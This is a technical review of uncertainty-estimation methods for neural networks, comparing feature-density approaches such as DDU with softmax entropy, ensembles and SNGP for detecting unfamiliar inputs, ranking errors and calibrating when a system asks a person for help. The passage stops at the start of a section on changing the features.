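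Suppose an ensemble's predictive entropy is 1 bit for both a shoe and a scrawl. The networks' predictions for the shoe differ widely, so its mutual information is high, at 0.8 bits. Their predictions for the scrawl are similar and uncertain, so its mutual information is only 0.05 bits. Subtracting mutual information from predictive entropy gives an average softmax entropy of 0.2 bits for the shoe and 0.95 bits for the scrawl. At least one network must therefore have lower softmax entropy for the shoe than for the scrawl, and an engineer who trains only one network may end up with such a network.

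Suppose one input's mutual information exceeds another's by more than $\delta$, and their predictive entropies differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The first input's average softmax entropy is then lower by more than $\delta - \varepsilon$, so its softmax entropy must be lower by more than that amount in at least one network.

The argument has several conditions:

- The predictive entropies must be similar. If the networks spread their guesses for the shoe over many digits, its predictive entropy might be 3 bits and its mutual information 1.8 bits. The average entropy would then be 1.2 bits, higher than the scrawl's 0.95, and the argument would not apply.
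- The ensemble's mutual information must measure epistemic uncertainty well. Mukhoti and colleagues limit their conclusion to architectures where it works in practice.
- The single network must come from the same training procedure as the networks in the ensemble.

Even when these conditions hold, the proof only guarantees that some networks, possibly a small minority, reverse the order of the two inputs. It also doesn't show that feature density is more consistent from one network to the next.

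Softmax entropy on unfamiliar inputs can vary between networks trained on the same data. Mukhoti and colleagues trained five networks on one-dimensional data with a gap in the middle and a region on each side where both labels occurred. All five had high entropy in the ambiguous regions, but in the gap their entropies ranged from low to high. The researchers also trained 30 Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers. The distribution of entropies again differed considerably between networks. Softmax entropy can still detect many OOD images, with an AUROC of 0.944 on this pair of data sets, but its value for any one unfamiliar image depends partly on which network is used.

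### Dirty-MNIST

Standard data sets contain few ambiguous images, so they are poor for testing whether a network can separate missing knowledge from ambiguous data. Mukhoti and colleagues created Dirty-MNIST, which combines the ordinary digits with an equal number of ambiguous ones, giving 120,000 training images and 20,000 test images. They made each ambiguous digit with a generative network that converts images into short codes and back, blending the codes of two different digits and converting the result into a new image. An ensemble of digit classifiers supplied several possible labels for each ambiguous image.

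The spectrally normalized ResNet-18 separated the clean and ambiguous test digits from FashionMNIST clothing with an AUROC of 0.999 using feature density, but only 0.830 using softmax entropy. The clothing and the ambiguous digits often had similar entropies. Half of the test digits were clean, so even if every clean digit had lower entropy than all the clothing, the AUROC for the ambiguous half would be only 0.66.

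The density was much lower for clothing than for digits, and its values for clean and ambiguous digits overlapped, as the two-score rule requires. Softmax entropy then identified the most ambiguous digits. The expected calibration error on the test set was 2.34%.

This is the clearest demonstration that one network can separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but three things made the test easier. Ambiguous digits make up half of the training set, so the Gaussians cover them well. Mukhoti and colleagues also discarded generated images on which the ensemble had high mutual information, because many were unreadable. The remaining ambiguous digits therefore had little epistemic uncertainty, at least by the ensemble's measure. Finally, the clothing looks nothing like either kind of digit.

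### Active learning with ambiguous images

Separating missing knowledge from ambiguous data is useful in active learning, because labels for ambiguous images cost as much as other labels but may improve the network less. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled MNIST digits, repeatedly added the five images with the highest uncertainty scores, and retrained the network each time until the training set had 300 images. The table gives the number of labels each method needed to reach 90% accuracy. The ensemble had three networks.

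| Score used to pick digits | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 245 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 185 |
| DDU, feature density | 160 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 155 |

DDU needed about a third fewer labels than softmax and only five more than the ensemble did with its best score, and it trained one network per round instead of three. On CIFAR-10, where the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, DDU again beat softmax and was competitive with the ensemble.

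The next experiment picked images to label from a pool of 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, so a random pick would be ambiguous about 98% of the time. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while the softmax network never got above about 50%. DDU and the ensemble's mutual information also did much better than DUQ, SNGP and the feature density of a VGG-16. When the ensemble picked images by predictive entropy, it did worse than DDU, and the gap grew with the training set.

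The result shows that DDU's density can be useful when a score that includes ambiguity would waste most of the labels. It is harder to explain why the density worked. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, but even the final training set had only about 30 images per class. With so few images, the covariance matrices have no inverse, so the scores depended heavily on how the researchers corrected the matrices. The network had also seen no ambiguous digits at the start, and DDU's rule does not guarantee that ambiguous digits have a higher density than unfamiliar clean digits.

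More recent experiments by Hofman and colleagues suggest that removing aleatoric uncertainty can be unhelpful in ordinary pools. On two tabular datasets, total uncertainty consistently picked better examples than epistemic uncertainty alone. The strongest methods on those datasets only recalibrated the class probabilities, which can capture only aleatoric uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty, though the gap was smaller.

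Hofman and colleagues suspect that aleatoric uncertainty helps because it is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are informative. They also caution that epistemic scores may have done badly because the estimates were poor, not because the idea is wrong. The two sets of results are compatible if the value of separating the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the pool. An uncertain image in an ordinary pool is often a difficult one whose label will help, while nearly every uncertain image in the 60-to-1 pool was too ambiguous for any label to settle.

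### When ambiguous inputs are rare

Most training sets contain far fewer ambiguous images than Dirty-MNIST. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, report that ImageNet has fewer examples near ambiguous images than near clear ones. An ambiguous photograph can therefore also be unfamiliar, and so may have low feature density.

Whether DDU flags such an image as OOD depends on how tightly the classes cluster. Suppose two classes have the same covariance in a 512-dimensional feature space, and a scrawl lies halfway between their means but is otherwise typical. About 99% of familiar images have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 589. If the scrawl is three standard deviations from each mean along the line between them, its squared distance is about 520, so DDU treats it as familiar. If it is ten standard deviations away, its squared distance is about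 611, and DDU flags most such scrawls as OOD.

Training that clusters each class more tightly can therefore make it harder to tell missing knowledge from ambiguous data. But if the training set contains enough ambiguous digits, they stretch the class Gaussians towards each other and raise the density between them, as probably happened with Dirty-MNIST.

Flagging a rare scrawl as OOD is partly right, because the network was trained on too few similar images to predict how people would label it. A few more examples would raise the density and remove that part of the uncertainty, but the entropy would stay high. Low density is therefore not evidence that the image is unambiguous. Someone using DDU to choose which images to label could spend much of the budget on rare scrawls before their density rose.

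### Scaling the class scores by density

*Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2024) combines density and class scores instead of using them one after the other. Its method, DAEDL, builds on evidential deep learning, which trains one network to output a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities, with one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ for each class. The predicted probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c$ divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum indicates more evidence.

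DAEDL fits Gaussians to spectrally normalized features, as DDU does, and rescales the log-density to a number $s(x)$ between 0 and 1. It then multiplies each class score $z_c$ by this number:

$$\alpha_c = e^{\,s(x)\, z_c}.$$

If two classes score 4 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.98 when $s = 1$, 0.88 when $s = 0.5$ and 0.5 when $s = 0$. Yoon and Kim prove that the prediction approaches an even split as an input moves infinitely far from the training data. This limiting behavior corrects softmax's tendency to be confident far from the data, but it guarantees little about near-OOD inputs.

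An even split is also the right prediction for a completely ambiguous familiar input, so the class probabilities alone again mix the two kinds of uncertainty. The total of the parameters can sometimes distinguish them. For an OOD input with $s = 0$, both parameters are 1 and the total is 2. For an ambiguous familiar input with $s = 1$, scores of 4 and 4 give a total of about 109, but scores of 0 and 0 also give a total of 2. The total therefore separates the two kinds of uncertainty only if training gives ambiguous inputs scores that are high as well as equal.

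The rescaling is also sensitive to outliers, because it sets 0 and 1 at the lowest and highest log-densities in the training set. If one damaged training image has a log-density of −900 and the rest range from 0 to 100, an OOD image at −200 gets $s = 0.7$ instead of 0. Yoon and Kim report state-of-the-art results in OOD detection and calibration, but those results don't establish that DAEDL separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

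### Independent tests of separation

Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented 19 methods and tested them on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and on CIFAR-10 with a Wide-ResNet-28-10. Not every test covers the distance and density methods:

| Test | DUQ | DDU | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting predictive entropy into two parts | no | no | no |
| OOD detection and human ambiguity, ImageNet | no | yes | yes |
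| OOD detection and human ambiguity, CIFAR-10 | yes | yes | yes |

DUQ had memory and stability problems on ImageNet. The entropy split needs a distribution over predictions, such as the outputs of several networks, so it doesn't apply to methods that give a single distance or density.

The split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty failed even for the methods it was designed for. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods tested, including deep ensembles. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rare, but Mucsányi and colleagues, using a related way of splitting the uncertainty, estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45 on ImageNet.

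This weakens the case for treating an ensemble's mutual information as the standard that DDU should match. It also limits the argument about softmax entropy, because if mutual information and average entropy usually rise together, an image on which the networks disagree will usually have high softmax entropy in a single network too.

Mucsányi and colleagues tested OOD detection on ImageNet using photographs with moderate blur, noise and other corruptions. DDU had the lowest AUROC of the methods tested, at 0.675, and the Mahalanobis method had the highest. The comparison favours the Mahalanobis method because they tuned it on corruptions of the same severity. Its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

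DDU's result also needs some caution. The networks started from pretrained weights, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues applied spectral normalization during a full training run. Mucsányi and colleagues also list DDU as needing a validation set to fit its uncertainty scores, while the original method fits its Gaussians to the training set. Blur makes a photograph unfamiliar, but it also removes detail, so a dog's breed may be harder for anyone to identify. A score that responds to ambiguity can therefore do well on this test without measuring epistemic uncertainty.

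Mucsányi and colleagues measured the ambiguity of ImageNet images directly, by calculating the entropy of the labels that several people had given each image. Nearly all methods had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with this human disagreement. The Mahalanobis score was uncorrelated with it, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be if ambiguous images are not also unfamiliar.

The Mahalanobis score and the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax network had a rank correlation of only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore recommend combining separate scores for the two kinds of uncertainty, and they note that this resembles DDU. This result supports the idea behind DDU's rule more than it supports DDU's own density. Low correlation alone also doesn't show that the scores separate the two kinds of uncertainty, since a random number would be uncorrelated with softmax entropy too. The Mahalanobis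 score also detected corrupted images, but only after tuning on similar ones.

Results on small images may also be a poor guide to results on larger ones. In nine of the 13 tasks, the rank correlation between methods' results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 0.5 or less. The best evidence that DDU can separate missing knowledge from ambiguous data comes from images even simpler than those in CIFAR-10.

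Hofman and colleagues (2026) include DUQ in their benchmark but mostly judge uncertainty scores by how well the scores work in particular tasks. They also use data sets in which several people labelled each image, to test methods that predict a set of classes or a set of possible class distributions. These labels could test DDU's rule more directly than OOD detection does. If the rule holds, softmax entropy among familiar images should rise with human disagreement while feature density stays about the same.

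## Whether the scores track errors well enough to trigger a request for help

A system should ask a person for help when its prediction is likely to be wrong. Detecting these errors is harder than detecting images from a different data set, which usually share some feature that the training images lack. For example, a detector can separate CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles from house numbers by one general difference in appearance. Misclassified images share no such feature, since a network may misclassify a sharp photograph of a dog and correctly classify a blurred one.

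Errors also depend on the network. Postels and colleagues call OOD detection model-agnostic, because an image shows a house number whichever classifier receives it. If two networks receive the same blurred picture of a truck and only one labels it correctly, an uncertainty score that tracks errors should be low for that network and high for the other, although the picture may be equally unfamiliar to both.

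### Rejection curves

A rejection curve shows how accuracy changes as a system passes more of its most uncertain predictions to a person. The horizontal axis gives the share passed on, and the vertical axis gives the accuracy of the predictions that remain. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right and passes on the most uncertain tenth, which is 100 images. The result depends on how many of its 100 errors are among them:

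| Ordering | Errors passed on | Errors left among 900 | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 90 | 90.0% |
| Useful | 40 | 60 | 93.3% |
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 100% |

With the useful ordering, 60 of the person's 100 checks are unnecessary. If the person makes no mistakes, the person and the network together get 94% of all the images right.

### DUQ on mixed test sets

Van Amersfoort and colleagues drew rejection curves for test sets that mix familiar and foreign images, counting every prediction on a foreign image as wrong. They argue that this test is closer to real use than AUROC, because the system has to reject both foreign images and familiar ones it misclassifies.

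The first mixture combined FashionMNIST clothing images with an equal number of MNIST digits. A perfect system would start at 50% accuracy and reach 100% after rejecting half of the images. The ensemble started slightly higher than DUQ because it classified 93.6% of the clothing correctly, compared with 92.4% for DUQ, but DUQ did better as the rejected share grew. The second mixture combined 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with about 26,000 images of house numbers, so even a perfect classifier would start at about 28%. On this mixture, DUQ and an ensemble of five networks had very similar accuracy curves.

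These curves mostly measure OOD detection. DUQ misclassifies about 760 of the 10,000 clothing images, so the digits account for 93% of the errors in the first mixture. House numbers account for about 97% in the second. If only one input in a hundred were OOD, DUQ would misclassify nearly seven in-distribution photographs for every OOD image. The curve would then depend mainly on whether the uncertainty score could identify those mistakes.

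### Measuring whether uncertainty follows errors

Postels and colleagues test this more directly by keeping the classes the same and gradually corrupting the images. A blurred photo of a dog still has a correct label, so they can check whether the network's uncertainty is higher when its predictions are wrong.

One of their measures is the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones. The other, the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC), summarizes a rejection curve in one number. Sort $N$ predictions from most to least certain. Let $F(q)$ be the accuracy of the most certain fraction $q$, and $F_R$ the accuracy expected from a random order, which is the accuracy of the whole set. Then

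$$\text{AULC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{F(i/N)}{F_R} - 1, \qquad \text{rAULC} = \frac{\text{AULC}}{\text{AULC of a perfect ordering}} .$$

Suppose four predictions, in order of increasing uncertainty, are right, right, wrong and right. Accuracy is 1 for the most certain prediction, 1 for the top two, 0.67 for the top three and 0.75 for all four. Dividing each value by the overall accuracy of 0.75, averaging the results and subtracting 1 gives an AULC of 0.139. A perfect ordering would put the wrong prediction last and give 0.25, so the rAULC, the ratio of the two, is 0.56. A random ordering gives an rAULC of 0 on average, and an uncertainty score that tends to be lower for wrong predictions gives a negative one.

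### Corrupted photographs

Postels and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on test images corrupted in one of 15 ways, such as noise, blur or fog, at five levels of severity. For each kind of corruption, they pooled the clean images with the corrupted ones from all five levels, then averaged the results over the 15 kinds and five training runs.

The comparison covered six single-network methods and three baselines. The baselines were softmax entropy, MC dropout and a deep ensemble, with mutual information as the score for the last two. The single-network methods were DUQ, SNGP, DDU, MIR (which adds a reconstruction task), DCU (which uses contrastive training) and PostNet. PostNet trains a separate normalizing flow for each class together with the classifier, and uses the density as its score. Accuracy in the table is for clean CIFAR-10 images.

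| Method | Accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 rAULC | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 88.2% | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| MC dropout | 88.5% | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Ensemble | 91.0% | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 90.3% | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| DUQ | 86.0% | 0.773 | 0.614 | did not converge | did not converge |
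| DDU | 88.4% | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.339 |
| MIR | 88.9% | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| DCU | 94.5% | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| PostNet | 88.2% | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.743 | 0.603 |

MC dropout and the ensemble ranked errors best. SNGP was the only single-network method that beat softmax entropy on both measures and both data sets. It took 0.44 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.36 for softmax and 5.17 for MC dropout with ten passes.

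Postels and colleagues conclude that feature-density methods are poorly calibrated under shift. Their results support this strongly for DDU but less clearly for the other density methods. MIR, DCU and PostNet roughly matched softmax entropy on CIFAR-10 and mostly fell somewhat behind it on CIFAR-100. DCU was the most accurate because of its long contrastive pretraining, but its uncertainty ranked errors only slightly better than MIR's on CIFAR-10.

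### Street scenes and simulated driving

Postels and colleagues tested three of the six methods on semantic segmentation. They left out DUQ because it did not converge, DCU because its contrastive training needs very large batches, and PostNet because its joint training was unstable.

The first test applied the same 15 kinds of corruption to the street scenes in Cityscapes. The second used images they created in CARLA, a driving simulator. For training and validation, they recorded 32 sequences of 500 frames in each of four simulated towns under a midday sun. For the test images, they lowered the sun in steps until it was five degrees below the horizon, and separately increased the rain in four steps.

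| Method | Cityscapes AUROC | Cityscapes rAULC | Driving AUROC | Driving rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| MC dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |

On the driving scenes, DDU was slightly worse than guessing at detecting errors, so requesting help at the lowest-density pixels would have worked no better than requesting it at random ones. MIR did better than DDU but much worse than softmax.

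On the driving scenes, the most realistic test, softmax entropy was about as good as any alternative. SNGP scored marginally lower than softmax entropy on both measures, although Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beat it. MC dropout also scored lower, and the ensemble scored higher only on AUROC.

A softmax score can rank most pixels well on average and still miss a large mistake that a driver would notice at once. In the paper's example images with the sun below the horizon, all the networks labelled nearly the whole sky as "building", and the softmax network was the most confident in that label. Its entropy was high mainly along object borders, while MC dropout, SNGP and MIR gave the mislabelled regions higher uncertainty.

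### Why density may rank errors poorly

Postels and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that features contain information unrelated to whether the prediction is correct. Rain might change the features of every road pixel and lower their density, even though the network still correctly labels the pixels as road. SNGP avoids part of this problem because its score comes from its class probabilities.

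The second explanation is that a density describes the training data using only one set of weights. Other weights would fit the same data and might give different predictions. Unlike a single density, an ensemble measures that disagreement. This can't fully explain DDU's results, because softmax entropy also comes from one set of weights and did much better.

Part of DDU's failure probably came from the implementation. The same study had found it weak even at OOD detection, and its clean accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 94.9% for the ResNet-50 version that Mukhoti and colleagues trained. The segmentation networks were also weak. Their average overlap with the true regions on clean Cityscapes images was 50–53%, compared with the 76.8% that Franchi and colleagues reported for a softmax network on the same dataset.

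Postels and colleagues also scored DDU by density alone, without the softmax entropy that its two-score rule uses for familiar inputs. Their results are evidence against using density to rank errors, but they don't show how well the two scores work together.

### DDU's results on segmentation

Tests by DDU's inventors were more favourable. Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, applied it to Pascal VOC photographs and compared it with softmax entropy, MC dropout and an ensemble of three. They chose a threshold, called every pixel above it uncertain, and computed three rates:

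- the share of certain pixels that the network labelled correctly
- the share of wrongly labelled pixels that it marked as uncertain
- the share of all pixels that were either certain and right or uncertain and wrong

Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 pixels correctly and marks 25 as uncertain, 12 of which are wrong. Of the 75 certain pixels, 67 are right, so the first rate is 67/75, or 0.89. Of the 20 wrong pixels, 12 are marked uncertain, so the second rate is 12/20, or 0.60. The third rate counts both the 67 pixels that are right and certain and the 12 that are wrong and uncertain, which gives 79/100, or 0.79.

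DDU outperformed the other methods on all three rates at most thresholds. In one example, the network mislabelled a large patch. Feature density was low across the whole patch, while softmax entropy was high only at the edges. Postels and colleagues saw the same weakness of softmax entropy on the darkened sky.

The contrast with Cityscapes has several possible causes. The Pascal VOC test involved no corruption or change of lighting, and the network was much more accurate, with an overlap of 78.5%. The measures also differ. An AUROC covers every threshold, while the three rates depend on which threshold is chosen. Entropy and density have no common scale, so their thresholds can't be matched directly. A method that marks more pixels as uncertain will usually catch more of the wrong ones, even if it is no better at ranking pixels by how likely they are to be wrong. Setting the thresholds so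 that each method marks the same share of pixels would remove this problem.

In the abstract of the later conference paper, Mukhoti and colleagues claim only that DDU matches deep ensembles on segmentation, whereas the workshop paper reported that it did better.

### DDU on corrupted CIFAR-10

On the same corrupted CIFAR-10 images that Postels and colleagues used, Mukhoti and colleagues found that DDU's density beat the other single-network scores across four network architectures. But their AUROC measured how well the score separated corrupted images from clean ones. A high uncertainty score for a corrupted image therefore counted as a success even if the network classified the image correctly, although it would be a false alarm if the aim were to find errors.

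Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 clean images and 70 of 100 blurred ones correctly. An uncertainty score ranks every blurred image above every clean one and is otherwise random. Its AUROC is 1 for detecting blur but only 0.72 for detecting errors, because the network classifies most of the blurred images correctly and the score doesn't separate them from the misclassified ones.

Both sets of results can therefore be right, because a density may detect corruption well but rank errors poorly. Better detection would not necessarily improve the ranking. The 0.72 comes entirely from the network misclassifying blurred images more often. Within the blurred images, where the person's help would be most useful, the score is no better than chance.

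### Adding density to the predicted uncertainty

If density is a poor error score by itself, another option is to let it adjust the uncertainty that the network already predicts. Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Regression*, do this for tasks where the network predicts a number, such as a temperature. An ordinary network of this type outputs a mean and a variance, and the variance reflects noise in the training data. Bui and Liu divide that variance by the feature density:

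$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{2\,p(z)\,e^{a(z)}},$$

where $z$ is the feature vector, $p(z)$ is its density and $a(z)$ is a learned linear function of the features. If $a$ stays the same and the density falls to a quarter, the predicted standard deviation doubles. The density doesn't enter the mean, so it widens the range around a prediction without moving it.

Bui and Liu first train the whole network without the density, then freeze the feature extractor and fit a normalizing flow to its features, and finally retrain the output layer with the density included. The last step matters because a raw log-density has no set relation to errors. Retraining lets the output layer learn how much a given change in density should affect the variance.

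Bui and Liu also measure calibration differently from Postels and colleagues. A forecast is calibrated if, for example, its 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time. It should also be sharp, meaning its ranges are narrow, because a forecaster could otherwise capture the true value by giving very wide ranges. Bui and Liu predicted hourly temperatures from 14 weather measurements and report that their method was better calibrated and sharper than an ensemble on both familiar and shifted data.

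The variance provably grows without limit as the density approaches zero. But the proof concerns distance between feature vectors, so it gives no useful guarantee if the features have collapsed. The final training step also uses only familiar data, so the output layer can learn how errors vary with density within that data, but not how quickly they grow outside it.

### What a threshold guarantees

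To decide when to request help, a system needs a threshold as well as a ranking of inputs by score. DDU sets its threshold so that 99% of the training images pass, but this doesn't determine how many foreign images the system will miss or how many of the predictions it accepts will be wrong.

The false-alarm rate on new familiar images may also be well above 1%, because training features can get higher density scores than test features. One cause is errors in the fitted covariances. The other is that training pulls the features of training images towards the rest of their class, while the features of new images may lie farther out. If the log-densities of familiar images follow a normal curve, and new images score one standard deviation lower than training images on average, a threshold that flags 1% of training images flags about 9% of new ones.

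Setting the threshold on held-out images, which were not used to train the network or fit the Gaussians, removes both problems. The resulting rate of help requests still applies only to similar images. If a car's threshold comes from daytime scenes, the rate can't be used to predict how often the system will ask for help at dusk.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns a held-out set into a guarantee. Suppose an engineer has uncertainty scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for $n$ held-out familiar images, and a new image has the score $s$. Its conformal p-value is

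$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of held-out scores that are at least } s}{n+1}.$$

The system requests help if $p \le \alpha$. If the new image comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all $n+1$ scores, so the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. This bound holds for any score, whether or not the features are Gaussian.

With 999 held-out images and $\alpha = 0.01$, the system flags a new image if at most nine of the held-out scores are at least as high as its own. With 50 held-out images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so the system could never flag an image at $\alpha = 0.01$.

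The guarantee has limits:

- It is an average over possible held-out sets. With 999 images, the actual false-alarm rate for one particular set typically differs from 1% by about 0.3 percentage points.
- It covers all familiar images together. A class that makes up 2% of the data could have half of its images flagged while the overall rate stayed at 1%.
- It assumes that new familiar images resemble the held-out ones. If the camera lens gets dirty, false alarms may become more frequent although the classifier still copes.
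- It doesn't limit the number of misses. A random score would also have a false-alarm rate of 1%, and it would catch only 1% of the errors.

Some methods calibrate a network for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which Postels and colleagues regard as only one part of a good uncertainty estimate.

The same reasoning can limit missed errors if the engineer has labels. Suppose the network gets 99 held-out images wrong. A threshold at the tenth-lowest score among those errors will miss at most about 10% of future errors of the same kind. If the network is 95% accurate, collecting that many errors takes about 2,000 labelled images. The guarantee again fails if the errors change, as they may when the lighting or weather changes.

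### How often the system would have to ask

Calibration can fix the miss rate, but the score then determines how many unnecessary requests the person receives. The AUROCs for corrupted CIFAR-10 images give a rough idea of the cost. Suppose the scores of right and wrong predictions follow normal curves with equal spread, and the engineer wants to catch 90% of the errors:

| Score | AUROC for errors | Errors missed | Right predictions sent to a person |
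|---|---|---|---|
| DDU density | 0.673 | 10% | 74% |
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 10% | 57% |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 10% | 47% |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 10% | 43% |
| MC dropout | 0.866 | 10% | 39% |

None of these scores would be good enough for a system meant to work mostly alone. With DDU's density, a person would have to check about three-quarters of the correct predictions. Accepting more missed errors would reduce the requests for help, and how many to accept depends on how much harm each one does and how valuable the person's time is.

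False alarms accumulate in a robot or car because its controller makes many decisions in one run. If each of 200 decisions had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 87% of ordinary runs would include at least one unnecessary request for help. The real share would be lower, since consecutive camera images look alike and their false alarms tend to occur together. An engineer can avoid this problem by calibrating the threshold on whole runs. For example, if the engineer took the highest score from each of 99 successful held-out runs and set the threshold at the fifth-highest of these values, requests would interrupt at most 5% of similar runs.

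The engineer also needs recordings of failed runs, because successful runs can't show how many failures the system would miss. The alarm must come early enough for a person to act, which neither AUROC nor a rejection curve measures. A density score may be unable to detect some failures. For example, a gripper can drop a familiar cup under ordinary lighting, even though every camera image before the slip is close to those in the training data.

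## Whether low feature density measures lack of knowledge

DDU treats low feature density as a sign of high epistemic uncertainty, but the two are linked only under certain assumptions about the data, the features and the task. Density describes where the training inputs lie, whereas epistemic uncertainty concerns how much the network still has to learn about the correct outputs.

A warehouse robot might photograph each object, use the image's feature vector to choose how hard to grip, and ask a person for help when the feature density is low. If low density measures lack of knowledge, the density for a kind of object the robot has never handled should be low when the robot needs more training to grip it well, and high when more training would hardly help.

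### Adding a point to the training data

Mukhoti and colleagues base their case for density on their definition of epistemic uncertainty, under which uncertainty about an input falls once that input is added to the training data. An unseen input has a low density, which rises after the input is added and the Gaussians are refitted.

For a single Gaussian and fixed features, a short proof shows that the density at the new point cannot fall. Let $S(\theta)$ be the total log-density of the existing training features under a Gaussian with mean and covariance $\theta$, and let $\ell(\theta)$ be the log-density of the new point. The old fit $\theta_0$ maximizes $S$ and the new fit $\theta_1$ maximizes $S+\ell$, so

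$$S(\theta_1)+\ell(\theta_1)\;\ge\; S(\theta_0)+\ell(\theta_0), \qquad S(\theta_0)\;\ge\; S(\theta_1).$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $\ell(\theta_1)\ge\ell(\theta_0)$. In practice the engineer also retrains the network on the new point, which moves all the features, so the proof no longer applies exactly.

DDU's active learning results fit this argument. Labeling digits with low feature density improved the network faster than labeling digits with high softmax entropy, as we would expect if the network lacked knowledge where density was low.

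### The variance of a linear output

A more precise argument comes from a model whose epistemic uncertainty has an exact formula. Suppose the robot's feature extractor is fixed and its output layer predicts the right grip force as $y = w\cdot\varphi + \text{noise}$, where $\varphi$ is the feature vector and the noise has variance $s^2$. Before seeing any data, the engineer assumes that each weight has mean 0 and variance $s^2/\lambda$. The matrix $\Phi$ has one row for each training example's features. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of the weights given the data is, up to a constant,

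$$-\frac{1}{2s^2}\Big[\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot\varphi_i)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2\Big].$$

This expression is quadratic in $w$, so the weights have a Gaussian distribution. Its matrix of second derivatives is $-(\Phi^{\top}\Phi+\lambda I)/s^2$, and the covariance of the weights is minus the inverse of that matrix. The variance of the prediction $w\cdot\varphi$ is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(\varphi) = s^2\,\varphi^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi+\lambda I)^{-1}\varphi .$$

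Under this model, epistemic uncertainty depends on the training data only through the location and number of the inputs, not the labels $y_i$. A measure of location can therefore serve as a proxy for it.

Adding an input to the training data also lowers the variance at that input, from $s^2h$ to $s^2h/(1+h)$. For example, if the variance for a new object is $4s^2$, one training example with the same features lowers it to $0.8s^2$.

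With many examples, the formula becomes a Mahalanobis distance. $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ is a sum over $N$ examples, so it grows in proportion to $N$, and $\lambda$ stops mattering in every direction where the data vary. Let one feature be the constant 1, so that the output has an offset, and call the other features $z$, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ over the whole training set. Measuring $z$ from its mean separates the constant from the other features, which gives

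$$\operatorname{Var}(\varphi)\approx\frac{s^2}{N}\Big[1+(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)\Big].$$

Ranking inputs by this variance is the same as ranking them by their log-density under a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features.

DDU instead fits one Gaussian per class, and its density can be low where the prediction's variance is also low. Suppose a single feature has two equally common clusters, centred at −2 and 2, each with a variance of 1. The overall variance is 5, so the prediction's variance is $1.8s^2/N$ at a cluster's centre and $s^2/N$ at the midpoint. But DDU's density at the midpoint is about a quarter of its value at a centre. The variance of a linear output is low between the clusters because data on both sides constrain the line. If the right grip force might curve between them, the low density would be the better guide. How much we can infer from an example about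 nearby inputs depends on how the answer can vary, which we cannot determine from density alone.

The link is weaker for classifiers. In the two-class version of the formula, each training example counts in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its predicted probability. An example at 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one at 0.99, so a dense cluster of easy examples reduces the variance only slightly.

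### Twice the data, the same density

Now suppose the engineer repeats every training grip and independently measures the right force again. Each feature vector then appears twice in the training data, so $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ doubles and the variance halves. But the mean and covariance of the features stay the same, and so does the density at every point. Because a normalized density must integrate to 1, it describes how the data are distributed rather than how many examples there are.

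A robot trained on 500 grips and one trained on 50,000 grips of the same mix of objects could therefore give a new mug nearly the same density, even though the variance of the second robot's prediction is about 100 times lower. DDU's threshold doesn't correct for this, because each robot's threshold would flag about 1% of its own training images, however many there are.

Density can also fall without any loss of knowledge. If the engineer doubles the training set by adding only tins, every other class's share of the data halves, so the log-density of a typical cardboard box drops by 0.69, even though the robot has as many examples of boxes as before.

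The count $N$ matters less when comparing inputs for the same robot, because dividing every variance by the same $N$ doesn't change their order. A density can still show which of two objects is less familiar, but not whether the robot has had enough practice with either.

### Changing the features

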